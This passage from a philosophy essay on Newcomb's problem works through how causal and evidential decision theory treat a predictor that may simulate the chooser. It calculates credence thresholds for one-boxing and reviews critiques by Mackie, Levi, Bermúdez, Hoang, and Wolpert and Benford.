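The expected gain from one-boxing is $374,750 at p = ½ and −$250 at p = 1. At p = 1, the other two simulations are certain to outvote the agent if it disagrees, so it does better to take the extra $1,000 in case it is real. The agent is indifferent when p is about 0.99983, and one-boxing with that probability is also the best policy.

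The advantage of taking one box is −$250 at p = 0 too, so a causal reasoner that is sure all the others will take both boxes should also take both. The agent needs an opinion about what the other choosers will do when there are three simulations and a majority vote, but not when there is only one simulation. In the three-simulation case, CDT can endorse taking both boxes every time.

### When nobody says how the predictor works

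Neal assumes the participant knows that the predictor uses simulation or has inferred it from the record, and he sets aside people who only suspect it. But someone who has heard only the standard statement may well only suspect it. The calculation below isn't from the literature, though it follows the pattern of Cooper and colleagues' coin-tossing predictor.

Let m be the agent's credence, before it asks which chooser it is, that the predictor runs one simulation and fills the box accordingly. Otherwise the predictor uses some method that involves no simulation. Suppose also that a simulation would be conscious, that the agent can't tell which it is, and that it cares about the real agent's money. Its credence in being the simulation is then

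- with halfing, s = m/2
- with thirding, s = m/(1 + m).

CDT recommends one-boxing when s is above 1/1001. This requires m to be above 2/1001 (about 0.2%) for a halfer and above 1/1000 (0.1%) for a thirder.

| Credence that the predictor simulates (m) | Causal advantage of one box, halfing | Causal advantage of one box, thirding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$500 | $0 |
| 1% | $4,005 | $8,911 |
| 10% | $49,050 | $90,000 |
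| 50% | $249,250 | $332,667 |

The last row covers the coin-tossing predictor. FDT recommends taking one box when the agent's credence that the predictor computed the agent's decision is above 0.001, and the thirder's threshold is the same.

Gallow expresses the usual view that a causal decision theorist will recommend keeping the £1,000 whether or not the genius can predict the choice. That is right for an agent that is certain it is not a simulation. But a causal reasoner that has to judge for itself how the predictor works, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor simulates people, should take one box.

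This conclusion depends heavily on shared aims. At m = 1%, to one-box, a thirder has to value a dollar for the real agent at least 10% as much as a dollar of its own, and a halfer about 20% as much. When the agent knew there was a simulation, 0.1% was enough. A completely selfish agent takes both boxes at any value of m. Doubts about functionalism also matter, because the agent could be the simulation only if the simulation is conscious. If the agent thinks a simulation is only 50% likely to be conscious, both thresholds for m double.

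The thresholds are also low only because the big prize is 1,000 times the small one. If it is k times the small one, m has to be above 1/k for a thirder and 2/(k + 1) for a halfer. Neal notes that some presentations use a smaller ratio, such as 100 or 10. At a ratio of 100 the thresholds are 1% and about 2%, and at a ratio of 10 they are 10% and about 18%. Somebody with no particular reason to suspect a simulation could easily have a value of m below the last two figures. The accuracy that EDT requires changes much less, rising from 0.5005 at a ratio of 1,000 to 0.505 at 100 and 0.55 at 10.

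A simulated agent may also doubt that there is any real prize, since people might run such simulations as research and never fill a box. These cases don't count towards m, because nothing the simulated agent does in them earns anyone any money. Suppose the agent gives a 2% chance to dealing with a simulator, but thinks nine simulators in ten never pay anyone. Then only 0.2% counts towards m, and a halfer would be close to indifferent between taking one box and taking both.

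If the agent is a simulation, the announcement is false about when the predictor fills the box, so it may also be false about the rule, and the predictor may reward people who take both boxes. If the agent thought this as likely as a simulator that rewards one-boxing, the two possibilities would cancel out, and the sure $1,000 would make taking both boxes the better choice. The problem as stated does give the agent a reason to think the second possibility more likely, because it describes a predictor that rewards one-boxing. But when m is only a fraction of a percent, the agent's choice depends on comparing two tiny probabilities, and it may have little evidence about either.

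A two-boxer can avoid this by stipulating that the predictor doesn't simulate anybody, which sets m to zero. That is a legitimate version of Newcomb's problem, but the stipulation adds to Nozick's text, just as the simulation does.

### Is the standard problem fully specified?

People argued about what the problem leaves out long before they worried about being simulations. Some of Gardner's correspondents thought the Being was physically impossible. One, the physicist George Fredericks, said it would need to know about every light signal that would reach the agent's eyes, and so would have to collect information faster than light. Sealing the room removes those signals, and Neal's simulator needs an isolated room, but Fredericks thought a closed room raised other difficulties. Others said that predictable decisions can't be free. Nozick replied that being able to predict a decision doesn't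 mean earlier events caused it.

In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered possible explanations of the predictor's success. If a trapdoor removed the million when the agent reached for both boxes, taking only one box would obviously be right, but the contents wouldn't be fixed in advance. If a hypnotist made people choose as he had predicted, they would have nothing to decide. Mackie concluded that no conceivable situation meets the whole natural specification of the problem. The simulation version fits this pattern quite well, because once we describe the prediction method in full, EDT and CDT agree and the agent no longer knows the order of events.

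Neal answers both Mackie and Bermúdez with the predictor that sorts people into groups. Bermúdez had challenged defenders of the problem to describe a case fully and explain how a rational agent could have the required probabilities. He suspects that in realistic cases the agent can find out whatever is readily available about the prediction before choosing, so its choice provides no further evidence. An agent facing Neal's predictor must not know its group, or at least must not know how the predictor treats that group. A simulation would satisfy Bermúdez's request for a full description, but EDT and CDT wouldn't disagree about the case unless the agent was selfish or sure that it was real.

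Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that "highly accurate" is ambiguous. It could describe a predictor that always predicts that people will take both boxes, as in Stalnaker's example, and is right because hardly anyone takes only one. The opaque box would then always be empty, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for both choices. Nozick seems to have intended this, since he says when giving the argument for taking one box that the Being will almost certainly have foreseen whichever choice you make.

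An evidential reasoner also needs to know how much the predictor knows about it. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, imagines a player called Alice and a predictor called Omega, which has all of Alice's data and more. Omega calculates the probability that she will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. If Alice thinks the extra data add no information about her decision, she should take both boxes, because Omega's estimate will equal her own whatever she does. If she thinks the data make Omega almost omniscient, she should take one. Hoang recovers the classical problem by supposing that Omega knows Alice's decision process and all its inputs, and so can simulate it.

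Suppose Alice thinks she is equally likely to choose either way, and expects Omega's well-informed estimate to be either 60% or 40%. The chance of a full box is then 52% if she takes one box and 48% if she takes both, so one-boxing is better by $39,000. If she instead expects an estimate of 51% or 49%, the two chances differ by only 0.04 of a percentage point, and two-boxing is better by $600. Neal's independence condition avoids the difficulty by stipulating the probability Alice should give to the prediction matching her choice.

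Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. A player they call Fearful thinks the predictor controls P(g | y), the probability of prediction g given the agent's choice y, while the agent controls only P(y). Fearful should take one box if the predictor is accurate enough. Another player, Realist, thinks the predictor controls P(g), while the agent sets the probabilities of y, which are the same whatever the prediction is. Realist should take both boxes.

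Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and the agent takes one box half the time. The agent then takes one box 90% of the time when the predictor has forecast one box, but only 10% when it has forecast two. Realist requires the choice to be independent of the prediction, and here it isn't. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, unless the agent always makes the same choice. They therefore call accuracy irrelevant, although it still matters to Fearful, who should take both boxes if it is below 0.5005. A longer version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), attributes the paradox to a statement that doesn't specify which game the agent is playing.

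Neal objects that Realist's game makes the choice and the prediction probabilistically independent, which removes the predictor's skill, the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers don't need to assume independence, because a prediction can be correlated with a choice that has no effect on it. This seems right. A causal reasoner can expect an empty box and still take both, so it isn't playing Realist's game.

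Wolpert and Benford say their solution doesn't depend on any view about causation. But they accept in a footnote that, in conventional game theory, the agent in Fearful's game would move first and the predictor would respond, which is the reverse of the order Newcomb stipulated. A simulated agent does move first, so an agent that can't tell whether it is simulated doesn't know whether it moves before or after the predictor, even with a complete description of the set-up.
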